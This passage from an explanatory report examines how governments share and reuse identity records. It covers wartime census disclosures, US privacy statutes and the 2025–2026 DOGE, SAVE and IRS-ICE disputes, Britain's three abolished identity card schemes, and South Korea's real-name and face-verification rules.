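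That promise lasted six more years, until Congress passed the Second War Powers Act in March 1942. The Act let the Census Bureau give other agencies information about individuals for use in the war. The army was then preparing to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. The bureau supplied counts of Japanese Americans, in some cities block by block, which helped the army plan the removal. Census law had never protected counts, so the bureau did not need the new Act to supply them.

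In August 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. It took about a week to fulfil the request, which was legal because Congress had suspended the rule against such disclosures. For decades the bureau maintained that it had not handed over names, but in 2007 the historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson published records of the disclosure.

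The suspension lapsed in 1947, so in effect it had a sunset clause, and individual answers became confidential again. An employee who discloses one can now go to prison for up to five years. But the government had already used the data before the suspension lapsed, and keeping individuals' answers secret still doesn't stop officials from using statistics to locate a group.

### The limits Congress added after Watergate

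Abuses of federal records by President Richard Nixon's administration shaped the next set of laws. White House staff gave the IRS a list of political opponents to investigate, and in 1973 Nixon signed an order letting the Agriculture Department inspect farmers' tax returns.

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without their written consent, unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. The two most relevant exceptions let officials inside the agency see a record if they need it for their duties, and let the agency share it for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose of collection and announced in advance. The Act also barred federal, state and local governments from denying anyone a benefit for refusing to give their Social Security number, except where a federal statute required the number or an older system already did. Two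 years later Congress let states demand it for taxes, welfare and driving licences, which covered much of what states would use it for.

Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress rewrote in 1976, is stricter. It makes tax information confidential unless the code permits disclosure, so a president can no longer open returns by order. An agency investigating a nontax crime generally needs a judge's approval to see what a taxpayer filed. It can get some other information, including an address, by written request, but the request must already include the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the legal authority and the reason. Only staff working directly on the criminal case may use the information. Unlawful disclosure can be a felony.

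The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 regulates computer matching, in which an agency compares two lists, such as welfare recipients and federal employees, to find everyone on both. Shared Social Security numbers had made this easy. Agencies must sign a written agreement that states the purpose of the match and the expected savings. A board inside each agency must approve the agreement, which lasts at most 18 months before renewal. An agency that finds a suspicious match must generally verify it independently and give the person a chance to respond before cutting off a payment.

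The 1988 Act's rules slow the matching of records but don't stop it. They mostly cover federal benefits, debts and payrolls, so they do little to restrain a check of voter rolls.

### DOGE and the case for joining records

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos", the kind of separation that India's Supreme Court had relied on when it upheld Aadhaar. He argued that silos hide waste and fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Agencies also rely on others to tell them when a pensioner has died. When Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to the SSA's full list of deaths, the department reported preventing or recovering over $31 million in improper payments in five months.

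The Treasury's match had one purpose and was authorised by statute. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in practice, wanted much broader access to SSA records. Musk publicised that the SSA's database listed millions of implausibly old people as alive. The agency's inspector general had already reported in 2023 that 18.9 million people aged 100 or more had no death on file, but that only about 44,000 of them were receiving payments. The badly outdated records were useful to anyone who wanted to use a dead person's number, but they were poor evidence of mass pension fraud.

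In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland blocked DOGE's access to personal data at the SSA, calling the search a "fishing expedition". The government argued that the Privacy Act permitted the access because DOGE staff at the agency needed the records for their work. On 6 June the US Supreme Court restored their access while the case continued. In August the SSA's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without adequate oversight.

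In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that some of what it had told the court was wrong. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the SSA had not approved. One of them had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to search voter rolls for fraud, although the SSA had found no evidence that the group received SSA data. Hollander has since refused to cancel an order that lets the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE defied her, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

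### Checking 65 million voters

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system, which Congress created in 1986 to check whether immigrants applying for public benefits were eligible. For almost four decades, an official typically entered one person's immigration number, and SAVE searched mainly DHS's own records. It generally couldn't verify anyone born in the United States, because DHS had no file on them.

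In 2025 DHS connected SAVE to the SSA's records. The federal appeals court in Washington describes the process in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). A state uploads a list of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS forwards the list to the SSA, which compares each entry with its own records and reports whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. DHS then passes results to the state. If the state supplied only part of a number, such as the last four digits, and the SSA finds a match, the SSA also gives DHS all nine digits to keep.

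The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,300. The government argues that even a few ineligible voters undermine public confidence, and that states have no comparable way to find them.

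Nobody has published a reliable national figure for how many of the 28,635 are citizens, but there is reason to expect a substantial share. The SSA has required evidence of citizenship from every applicant only since 1978, and it updates a record only when the holder reports a change. An immigrant who becomes a citizen without telling the SSA may therefore still be listed as a noncitizen. In Travis County, Texas, officials found that about a quarter of the voters SAVE had flagged had already shown the state proof of citizenship. Roughly 800,000 people naturalise each year, so outdated records for a few percent of one year's new citizens could produce as many flags as the whole national search. States are supposed to ask flagged voters for proof before removing them, which limits the damage but puts the burden on people who may have done nothing wrong.

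In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the new SAVE for violating the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule and administrative law. The appeals court voted two to one against suspending her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments on the Social Security Act too late.

The US Supreme Court suspended it anyway on 25 September, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law under which, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, no agency or official may restrict the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with DHS. The majority thought this law probably overrides the privacy statutes, since officials would otherwise have to break one law to obey the other. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with the two other liberal justices, argued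 that the 1996 law restrains only agencies and officials, and that this restriction came from Congress's own statutes. The majority called that distinction illusory because a law needs someone to enforce it.

Jackson's reading seems more natural. Congress passed the 1996 provision during disputes with cities that told their employees not to cooperate with immigration authorities, and a repeal of federal record secrecy would be odd in that context. The Supreme Court's order is provisional, but if the majority's reasoning becomes final, it could apply to any federal record that mentions citizenship, perhaps including answers to Census Bureau surveys.

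DHS also plans to use federal records to compile "State Citizenship Lists" of adult citizens in each state. Trump ordered the lists in March 2026, and the Supreme Court let the work proceed in *Trump v. California* (2026). States don't have to use the lists, but a system Congress built to check individual immigrants' benefit claims may now help produce something close to a national register of citizens.

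### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

Immigrants without legal status can pay US income tax, and for decades the IRS could assure them that Section 6103 kept their details from immigration authorities. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed on a procedure for sharing addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Deportation is usually a civil matter, so the agreement relied on the law's exception for criminal investigations, citing offences such as staying after a final removal order. The administration defended such sharing as "essential to identify who is in our country", according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*.

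ICE asked the IRS for the latest addresses of up to 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS provided 47,289. The law required ICE to first supply an address for each taxpayer. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS's automated check accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that was not a real postal code. The check then found most of the people by their taxpayer numbers. Only 4,594 of the disclosures were based on a proper address match, according to FedScoop.

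In February 2026, the IRS admitted that some requests had contained incomplete addresses and said this affected nearly 5 percent of the disclosures, Thomson Reuters reported. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly counted every case in which the IRS had matched a taxpayer number without confirming the address, and found that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", or 90 percent of the total, according to Fortune (2026). Her count follows the statute more closely, because the address requirement obliges investigators to know something about a suspect before they ask, and matching by number removed that obligation.

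Two days before Kollar-Kotelly's ruling, the appeals court declined to block the agreement itself in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026). It held that Section 6103 clearly allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request, according to the blog Notice & Comment. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that a government lawyer later conceded the sharing had not complied with the law but called this an error rather than a policy.

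On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the order blocking the procedure. The government complained that this hindered law enforcement, but Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that it was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". ICE can still ask for addresses, but it has to supply the details the statute requires for each person, which makes a request for a million people much harder to prepare.

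### Exceptions, weak enforcement and open breach

Legal exceptions to the limits have affected more people than violations of them. Congress wrote most of the laws that spread the Social Security number, and the search of 65 million voters' records has resumed because of a clause in an immigration statute. The IRS's unlawful disclosures concerned fewer than 50,000 people. DOGE's access to SSA records is harder to classify as either. It rested on the Privacy Act's exception for officials who need records for their duties, and the Supreme Court restored it without finally deciding whether the exception applied.

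Violations are easier to prove when an exception to a privacy law spells out its requirements. Section 6103 lists what a valid request must contain, so a judge could compare the IRS's files with the list and count the violations. The Privacy Act allows sharing when an official "needs" a record or a new use is "compatible" with the old one, and lawyers can argue for years about whether either condition is met.

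Weak enforcement of the Privacy Act gives agencies less reason to comply with it. In 2002 federal investigators compared records on about 45,000 pilots in northern California with SSA files, looking for people who claimed disability benefits while telling the aviation regulator that they were fit to fly. The match found pilots who had lied about their health, and prosecutors charged dozens. One of them, Stanmore Cooper, had hidden his HIV infection from the regulator. He pleaded guilty, then sued over the exchange of his records. A trial judge found that the agencies had violated the Privacy Act, but in 2012 the Supreme Court held that Cooper could not recover damages for emotional distress, the only harm he claimed, so the agencies paid him nothing for the violation.

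Courts can order an agency to stop sharing data, but by then it may have already shared it. The IRS had sent all 47,289 addresses before Kollar-Kotelly blocked the procedure. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to its records on millions of people, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Judge*. She had ordered a halt to the access in June 2025, months after it began. The plaintiffs are still asking for any copies held by DOGE staff to be deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Cote will decide on a remedy later, according to Trujillo (2026) in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

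## British identity cards: three schemes, three abolitions

The American laws in the last section limit how agencies may use records but leave the records in place. Britain has instead scrapped three identity schemes, each time under a new prime minister's government. It issued identity cards in the Second World War, legislated for new ones in 2006 and announced a digital version in 2025. Some of the data and checking services outlived the cards or developed alongside them, so even abolition, which should be the surest protection against function creep, may not prevent it.

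### The wartime register

Parliament passed the National Registration Act in September 1939, days after Britain entered the war. At the end of that month, enumerators went house to house recording each person's name, sex, date of birth, marital status, occupation and address. Each civilian received a numbered card, usually without a photograph.

The government wanted the scheme for organising conscription and labour, for security, and for rationing. A 1915 register had gone out of date because people had little reason to report a change of address. This time officials tied registration to ration books, so anyone who let it lapse risked losing food. The link also made it harder to draw rations twice, which was probably the card's main achievement against fraud.

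Clement Attlee's Labour government kept the card after the war, and more officials found uses for it. Post Office clerks, for example, asked for it at the counter. Writers often say the system had 39 uses by 1950. The figure seems to come from the historian Jon Agar's *Identity cards in Britain* (2005), and to count government agencies that used the records rather than separate uses. It still shows how far the register had spread beyond its three original purposes.

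The Act also let a uniformed constable demand the card. Anyone not carrying it could take it to a police station within two days. In December 1950 Constable Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, a former Liberal parliamentary candidate, for speeding in north London and asked for his card. Willcock refused to show it, then or later. Magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment.

Seven judges heard Willcock's appeal, *Willcock v Muckle*, in June 1951. He argued that the Act had lapsed because the emergency that produced it was over. He lost because Parliament had provided that the Act would last until the government formally declared the emergency at an end, which it had not done. Ministers could therefore keep the power by doing nothing, whereas a sunset clause with a fixed date would have forced them to ask Parliament for an extension.

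The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, nevertheless criticised the police for demanding cards from every motorist they stopped. Parliament had passed the Act for security, he said, and it was unreasonable to ask for the card of a woman who had parked too long outside a shop. Using wartime powers this way "tends to turn law-abiding subjects into lawbreakers". His remarks did not change the law, but opponents of the card could now cite the Lord Chief Justice in their support.

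Winston Churchill's Conservative government abolished the card in February 1952, partly to save money. Food rationing continued until 1954, so the card was evidently no longer essential to it. The National Health Service had built its central register from the wartime one, and the minister told Parliament that the service would keep using the identity numbers. This reuse was open, and it was useful because a health service needs to tell patients apart. But it meant that people no longer had to show a card, while the unique identifier behind it remained in use.

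### The National Identity Register

Tony Blair's Labour government proposed an "entitlement card" in 2002, mainly to deal with identity fraud, illegal working and misuse of public services. Ministers later emphasised terrorism more, although the home secretary, Charles Clarke, doubted that cards would have prevented the London bombings of July 2005.

The Identity Cards Act 2006 allowed officials to use the system to protect national security, combat crime and illegal working, control immigration and deliver public services efficiently. These purposes were so broad that purpose limitation would have excluded very little. Later governments could have added many new uses within them, so critics would have struggled to call the growth function creep.

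The planned National Identity Register was a central database like India's. It was to hold each person's names, past and present addresses, nationality, photograph, fingerprints and possibly iris scans, along with the numbers of other documents such as passports. It would also have logged each time someone obtained information from a person's entry, and who obtained it. Such a log helps to catch officials who look up records without good reason but, like Aadhaar's, it would also have recorded which organisations had checked a person. The Act gave the intelligence agencies access to the log, and the police could obtain it in cases of serious crime.

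The government planned to enrol people when they applied for passports and to leave making enrolment compulsory for everyone to later legislation. The Act ruled out any requirement to carry the card at all times, but a registered person who failed to report a change of address risked a penalty of up to £1,000. *The Identity Project* (2005), a report from the London School of Economics, estimated that the scheme would cost between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion over ten years, compared with the government's estimate of £5.8 billion. Confidence in the government's handling of data fell further in November 2007, when the tax authority admitted losing two discs containing the details of 25 million people.

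In 2009 the government began selling the cards to volunteers in Greater Manchester for £30 each. About 15,000 people had one when Labour lost office in May 2010. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who formed the next government, had both promised to scrap the scheme. Their Identity Documents Act, passed that December, cancelled the cards and required the government to destroy the register within two months. In February 2011 contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes.

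This abolition removed more than the other two did. It was also easy, because no bank, employer or public service depended on the cards. In India, by contrast, a judge who wanted to shut down Aadhaar had to consider how hundreds of millions of people would collect their food without it.

After the repeal, the government continued to issue biometric cards to foreign nationals, calling them residence permits. It had issued these cards since 2008 under a separate immigration law. Police can search the immigration service's fingerprint databases directly, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

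### The digital ID plan of 2025

In September 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the third scheme, which aimed to stop people without permission to work from finding jobs. Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch 'fiasco'* quotes him as saying in a speech that "you will not be able to work in the United Kingdom" without a digital ID. Workers would keep the credential on their phones, and employers would have to check it.

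Employers already had to check that new staff could work legally. A signed digital credential would have been harder to forge than a paper document, but it would have done nothing about employers who knowingly hire people off the books. Ministers never explained why such employers would check a digital ID more diligently than they check papers, as Dunlop and Rutter point out in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank.

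A petition against the plan collected 2,984,192 signatures, according to a commentary from Bangor University. In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement to hold the ID. Computer Weekly reported that it also changed the main purpose of the scheme, which had not yet been built, from reducing illegal immigration to making public services easier to use.

One compulsory element remained. The Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (HC 986, 20 May 2026) notes that the government still meant to make digital right-to-work checks mandatory by the end of the Parliament, though people could pass them without the government's ID. The cross-party committee said that ministers had not explained this properly to the public. It asked for safeguards against expanding the ID's use without Parliament's prior approval. Eight months after the launch, it was also still asking the government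 to clarify whether people would hold their own data in a digital wallet or the state would hold it in a database.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published two weeks later, supported a voluntary ID but found its design, cost and scope uncertain. The MPs also thought the government was falling short of the information security standards it needed to win public trust.

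Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, cancelled the scheme as he took office. His spokesperson said its time and resources would go to needs such as the cost of living (Bruce, 2026, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*). The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had put the cost at about £1.8 billion over three years. The new government said the savings would help pay for a tax cut on household electricity (SC Media, 2026, *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme*). Dunlop and Rutter reply that there was little to save, because the spending review had never funded the scheme.

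### Did privacy or poor process sink it?

The size of the petition suggests that Britons rejected the plan because they feared surveillance. Bangor University's commentary takes a similar view, blaming the word "mandatory" and saying that worries about privacy, exclusion and government overreach overwhelmed the case for the scheme.

Dunlop and Rutter think poor policy-making had left the plan "pretty much dead on arrival". Starmer's office developed it in secret, without a manifesto commitment or a budget, and announced it around a party conference with little supporting analysis. Three departments shared responsibility for it. Public consultation came too late to do much to shape the plan or prepare people for it.

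Polling gives their account some support. In August 2025, 57 percent of respondents told Ipsos that they supported a national identity card, though many had concerns about data security. The Home Affairs Committee cites figures showing that support for digital ID fell from 53 percent in November 2024 to 31 percent after Starmer announced his plan. People had therefore not ruled out identity cards in principle. But the drop doesn't show whether they disliked the way he launched the plan or the fact that it was compulsory, since they learned of both together.

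The two explanations probably fit different stages. Public opposition, much of it about privacy and compulsion, forced the retreat in January. The remaining scheme was voluntary and had a new purpose, no agreed budget and few defenders, so a new prime minister could cancel it with little political risk. Burnham, who had been a junior minister responsible for the 2006 scheme, objected more to wasted effort than to surveillance. Days after Starmer's announcement, he warned that the new scheme could take up a huge amount of time and come to nothing.

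Blair's scheme, by comparison, had years of consultation and debate behind it. It also faced strong privacy objections, yet it became law and reached the public before an election ended it. Starmer's plan might well have got further with better preparation. If poor process was the main obstacle, a more competent government could correct it, so the defeat offers less protection against a future scheme than one might infer from the petition.

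Some supporters think Starmer should have presented the scheme as a way to reduce fraud. According to a Bangor University commentary, identity theft costs £1.8 billion a year and the government gave this too little attention. That is more than UK Finance's total for all fraud losses in 2023, so the two figures must cover different losses. A credential for right-to-work checks would have stopped only some identity theft. If banks and shops had adopted it too, it would have been more useful against identity theft and AI impersonation, but it would also have been a much more general identity system than the one Starmer announced.

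### The services that continued

The cancellation left Britain with several ways to prove identity online. Certified private companies carry out about five million right-to-work checks a year, according to the Home Affairs Committee. They work under the government's trust framework, a set of rules for digital identity services that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave a statutory basis. Biometric Update's *The UK national digital ID is dead* predicts that British digital identity will rely mainly on these companies and GOV.UK Wallet, an app for holding official documents.

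The compulsory part of Starmer's plan may therefore return through private verification. Dunlop and Rutter presume that right-to-work checks will still become digital, with private companies carrying them out. In September 2026, Burt (2026), in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, described certified private verification as nearing mandatory status. A worker could then avoid a state-issued ID but would still need a digital identity check. Spreading checks among many companies avoids a single government log, though each company keeps its own records. McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*, reports that an official review found gaps in the alternatives for people who can't or won't use biometrics. Age checks on websites have brought these companies more customers.

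GOV.UK One Login gives people one account for many government services. It replaced GOV.UK Verify, in which private companies confirmed people's identities and a central hub kept those companies from learning which service a person wanted. Verify protected privacy fairly well but often failed to identify people. According to UK Parliament's *Digital ID*, the Public Accounts Committee found in 2019 that Verify had missed all its original performance targets. One Login is more convenient, but a single account across departments can reveal more about the services a person uses.

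A debate about cards can obscure the benefits of these systems. Burt (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says digital identity can be built with existing foundations* that the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, concluded in 2026 that digital identity could reduce fraud and improve services, and that the government could build on what it already had. None of this requires a new card or a campaign to enrol the whole population, so it is unlikely to provoke another petition with three million signatures.

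### Police searches of passport photographs

The government destroyed the register of 15,000 cardholders but kept a far larger collection of passport photographs. The Passport Office holds these and other passport data for 80 years under the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise without an Act of Parliament. This legal basis might not satisfy the Indian Supreme Court's demand for a law.

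Police normally compare an unknown face, such as one from CCTV, with photographs of people they have arrested. They run over 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. If that fails, they can ask Home Office staff to search passport and immigration photographs, which can identify a suspect who has never been arrested or a person who has died without papers. Under the Home Office's published policy, the search must concern serious crime, national security or the protection of life, the intrusion must be proportionate, and police must first have exhausted less intrusive methods.

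Police face searches of the passport database remain rare but have become more common. The campaign groups Privacy International and Big Brother Watch reported in 2025 that the number rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Ministers said in 2025, during debates on a bill to widen police access to driving-licence records, that police did not run face searches on licence photographs.

In December 2025 the government asked the public when police systems should be able to search other official databases directly, "such as the passport and immigration databases". Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes the proposal as also covering driving licences. The consultation paper cited a survey in which 68 percent of people were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photographs and 67 percent with searches of licence photographs.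 It also asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve each search. Direct access would be quicker, but it would bypass the Home Office employee who can now refuse a request, as India's identity authority refused one from the Delhi police.

The government published its proposals on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a legal code of practice, independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. It does not mention searches of passport or licence photographs. The introduction to the formal response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), says the law will give authorised users "specific powers and obligations", but does not say whether those powers will include direct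 searches.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. He welcomed the plan but wanted more detail, including how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he says he expects that detail in the Police Reform Bill.

The rules on passport photographs will matter more as police begin checking faces on the street. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a trial in which 100 officers can scan people's faces with a handheld device without their consent, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The Home Office's consultation describes this kind of check as comparing a face with photographs of people police have previously arrested, so it cannot identify most people an officer might stop. If Parliament let the same device search passport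 photographs, an officer could identify most British adults on the street without asking for an identity card.

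## Real-name rules for internet and phone accounts in South Korea and China

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required big websites to verify who was posting on them, in the hope that people would behave better if the authorities could find them. Researchers measured the rule's effects, whereas Britain's last two identity schemes ended before anyone could measure their effect on fraud. The Constitutional Court struck the South Korean rule down, partly because abuse had hardly fallen. South Korea has since returned to identity checks to fight phone scams, and China has built a state service that identifies people to websites without giving their names.

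### How the 2007 rule worked

South Korea began giving citizens resident registration numbers in 1968 to help catch North Korean infiltrators. The 13-digit number includes the holder's birth date and sex. By the early 2000s, banks, employers and the operators of most large websites were asking for it.

South Korea's first legal requirement to verify people online applied only to election-related websites. A 2004 amendment to the election law made users enter their resident registration number before posting on these sites, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs. Around 2005, internet users exposed and harassed several people, and politicians began to consider a general rule. Parliament passed one in January 2007, and it took effect that July.

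The rule first covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for all types of sites. The number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153 in a year, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 ruling on the law, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*.

To comment, a person typically entered their name and resident number, and a credit rating agency confirmed that the two matched. The person could then post under a nickname, which hid their real name from other readers. The website had to keep the identity data until six months after the comment came down, or indefinitely if nobody deleted it. Investigators could ask for the data without a warrant.

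As with the American Social Security number, a match did not prove that the person typing the number was its owner.

### What happened to abusive comments

The most quoted result comes from the Korea Communications Commission, which enforced the rule. It found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of all comments in 2007 to 13.0 percent in 2008. That is a drop of 0.9 percentage points, or about one-fifteenth of the 2007 share, though Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, reports it as a 0.9 percent decrease.

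That figure probably understates the effect, because the rule was already in force for the second half of 2007. The information ministry had earlier reported that the share of malicious comments fell from 15.8 to 13.9 percent in the first months. If the two surveys are comparable, the share fell by nearly a fifth in total. Neither survey compared the websites with similar ones outside the rule, so some of the drop may have had other causes.

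*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) treated the law as a natural experiment and compared comments on two websites from 2005 to 2010. Swearing and similar language fell by as much as 30 percent overall, but the study found no significant change in individual users' behavior. These findings could both be true if the mix of commenters changed, for instance because some of the rudest people left or posted less often. A 30 percent reduction would be a real benefit to the people being insulted, though most of the abuse would remain.

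The rule also affected people who weren't abusive. *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010), published in a Seoul National University journal, compared online message boards before and after the rule applied. It found fewer posts, comments and participants afterward, and more people deleting what they had written. If polite and abusive users leave at similar rates, the abusive share of comments stays the same even though there are fewer comments. On some sites, participation seems to have recovered after the initial drop.

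Several things probably limited the rule's effect. Many large sites had already collected resident numbers when people opened accounts, so their users were not truly anonymous before 2007. Commenters kept their nicknames, so their friends and employers still couldn't tell which comments were theirs. A determined abuser could also use someone else's number. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) nevertheless judged the rule a partial success that had kept public support.

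### Thirty-five million stolen accounts

In July 2011, when South Korea had about 50 million people, hackers stole data on about 35 million accounts from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications. The stolen records included names, phone numbers and email addresses, along with encrypted passwords and resident numbers. The hackers got into the company's network through a tampered update to a common file-compression program.

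Korean sites were collecting resident numbers long before the real-name rule, so the rule was only partly to blame. But it required large sites to hold identity data and made deleting that data legally risky. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) notes that the system applied to Cyworld and the big Korean portals but not to Facebook and Twitter. Korean users could therefore avoid identity checks by moving to an American service.

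Until 2017, South Koreans could hardly ever change their resident numbers, even after a leak. Criminals can impersonate a person's bank much more convincingly if they know that person's name, resident number and phone provider. The digital rights group Open Net argues in *Ministry of Science and ICT Must Scrap the Illegal and Human Rights-Violating* (2026) that leaked resident numbers fuel voice phishing, the Korean term for phone scams. If so, data that websites collected partly to discourage insults has helped people commit fraud.

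Parliament responded in early 2012 by banning most websites from collecting resident numbers. The ban took effect that August, the same month as the Constitutional Court's ruling.

### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

Three internet users and the news company Media Today had challenged the rule. On 23 August 2012 the judges ruled unanimously that it violated free expression, press freedom and people's control over their personal data. They accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable way to pursue it. They ruled against it because it restricted more than necessary and achieved too little in return.

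The judges thought the authorities could usually trace an abuser through an internet address, and that websites could already remove or block illegal posts. An abuser might avoid being traced by using another person's computer, but might also get around the real-name rule by using another person's resident number. The judges also objected that identity data could be kept indefinitely, and said the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

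In weighing the rule's benefits, the judges cited the government's own research, which had not shown a significant drop in defamatory or insulting posts. Users were also moving to foreign sites and social networks that the rule did not cover. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident number could not post at all. The judges saw a significant risk that police would request the data and use it for purposes other than the one for which websites had collected it.

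India's Supreme Court accepted the government's figures when it weighed Aadhaar's benefits against its harm to privacy. The Korean judges examined whether the real-name rule worked and found that it mostly didn't. Their ruling is therefore a strong precedent against ineffective identity checks but a weaker one against effective checks. If abuse had fallen by half, the judges would have had a much harder time balancing the interests.

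Police kept their access to user data because the Constitutional Court dismissed the challenge to the clause that let investigators ask companies for users' details, according to *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), a statement by the Korean civic group PSPD. Ten years later, the Court found that clause defective because nobody had to tell users about the requests. Since 2024 the authorities have had to notify users afterwards.

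### The identity duties that survived

The election-period rule lasted until January 2021, when the Court struck it down too, a decision described in Election Judgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*. Government websites can still verify everyone who posts on them. The Court upheld that duty by five votes to four in 2022, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. In 2019, the Court had also upheld the law requiring phone companies to identify their subscribers.

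Many Korean websites still need to know who their customers are, for example to take payments or keep children away from adult material. They can't ask for resident numbers, so they send people to an identity verification agency. Digital Today's *New identity verification agency designation process launched* (2026) reports that there were 23 of these agencies in April 2026, including banks and card companies. People often prove their identity with a phone registered in their name.

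The agency uses the resident number to generate a code called "connecting information", which it gives to the website. The website can't turn the code back into the number, so a leak does less damage. But a person's code is the same on every website, so it is still a unique identifier.

South Korea's government has begun to regulate the handling of these codes more closely. KISA's *2026년 연계정보 안전조치 실태점검 설명회* (2026), a briefing from the national internet security agency, describes an inspection of services that received at least 1,000 codes or similar records in 2025. A company that looks up codes without storing them may still count as handling them. Stricter duties, including encryption and separate storage, are due to begin in May 2027.

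### Face checks for new phones

As websites relied more on phones to identify people, phones registered in someone else's name became more useful to criminals. Koreans call these "daepo" phones. A scammer can use one to call victims without revealing who he is, or to receive the codes needed to open a bank account in the victim's name.

Data breaches made this easier. In 2025 SK Telecom, the largest carrier, lost SIM data on about 23 million subscribers. That December, the science ministry announced that customers opening a new line would have to show their face. It said this could "fully prevent" criminals from activating phones with stolen or fabricated identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea to mandate face biometrics for new mobile numbers by 2026*.

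The pilot began on 23 December 2025. Customers scanned a QR code and opened PASS, an identity app run by the phone companies. The software compared the customer's live face with the photo on their identity card, without searching a database. The ministry said the system does not store the biometric data.

Even if that is correct, contractors' systems still process the data. Digital Today reported that the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, investigated the pilot and in May 2026 called for those systems to process less of it. The regulator also found that the law did not clearly allow this use of facial data. Customers could not get a phone contract without consenting, so they had no real choice.

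The National Human Rights Commission had raised similar objections in March. It pointed out that people need phones for banking and public services, according to Asia Economy's *Human Rights Commission Recommends Reconsidering Mandatory Facial Recognition for Mobile Phone Activation*. It asked for a clear legal basis and other ways to prove identity. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition against the plan, as 강 (2026) reports in *안면인증 실효성 논란 '가중'···상용화 앞두고 불만 여전*. In the petition, they argued that the check in effect forced people to give up biometric data they could never change after a leak.

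The ministry postponed the full launch from March to July, and by then the face check was no longer compulsory. Customers could instead use the government's mobile identity card or a copy of their resident record issued the same day. *휴대폰 안면인증 6일 시행…모바일신분증 대체로 혼란 최소화* (박, 2026) attributes these alternatives to the two commissions' recommendations. Until October, shops could also activate a phone after a failed face check if they recorded what had happened.

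On 1 December 2026 the cabinet approved a decree that gives the face check an explicit legal basis. It also gives customers another alternative, which is to combine two private methods, such as a bank-account check and a text-message code. Phone companies have three months to prepare for it. The government did most of what the commissions had asked, but by decree rather than by an Act of Parliament.

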